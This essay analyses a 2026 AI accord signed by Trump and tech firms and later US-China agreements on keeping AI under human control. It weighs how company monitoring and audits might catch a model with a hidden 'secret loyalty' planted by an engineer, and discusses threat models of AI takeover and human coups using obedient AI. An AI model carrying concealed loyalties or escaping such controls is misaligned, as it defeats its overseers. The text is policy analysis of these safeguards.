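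The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord. Each company promises "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promises an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of its board to oversee both.

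These measures could help prevent an AI takeover, but they do less to prevent a human one. An auditor who checks whether a model behaves as intended might discover a secret loyalty that a rogue engineer had added, but might see nothing wrong with a model that openly obeys the company's chief executive, because the company may have intended that. None of the four promises limits what the leaders of a company or a government may do with AI, or requires them to share their best systems.

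The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Baker Botts notes that it also has no formal enforcement mechanism. If a company broke the accord, its auditor could complain, but the accord wouldn't require anyone to act on the complaint.

The accord's signatories said "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles, and some states had passed their own AI laws. At the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

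The accord also illustrates a conflict between competition and safety. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring think may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Competition law is partly meant to stop a few companies from gaining too much power together, but it could also prevent them from agreeing on precautions.

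The United States and China have begun to cooperate too. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to share ways of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The quotation comes from the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account of the speech.

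Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither report mentions inspections or penalties, so for now the agreement seems to depend on each leader keeping his word.

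Requiring human involvement is a sensible safeguard against an AI starting a war by itself. It offers no protection against a president who commands an army of obedient machines, because a human is involved in that case too. To guard against a coup, the two countries would need a rule that sets how many people must agree to an order and ensures that those people can safely refuse. For example, requiring three officials from separate institutions to approve any major attack would offer some protection, as long as the president couldn't dismiss all three.

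Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An understanding that depends on two men's friendship may not last under their successors, and a good dictatorship has the same weakness.

Neither country seems to be moving towards a world authority. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at the same summit, Trump rejected any global regulation that would control or restrain AI. Three days before he met Xi, the US tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American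 companies to keep their lead. If the restrictions work, China will be less able to misuse the most advanced AI, but also less able to resist anyone who seizes control of America's.
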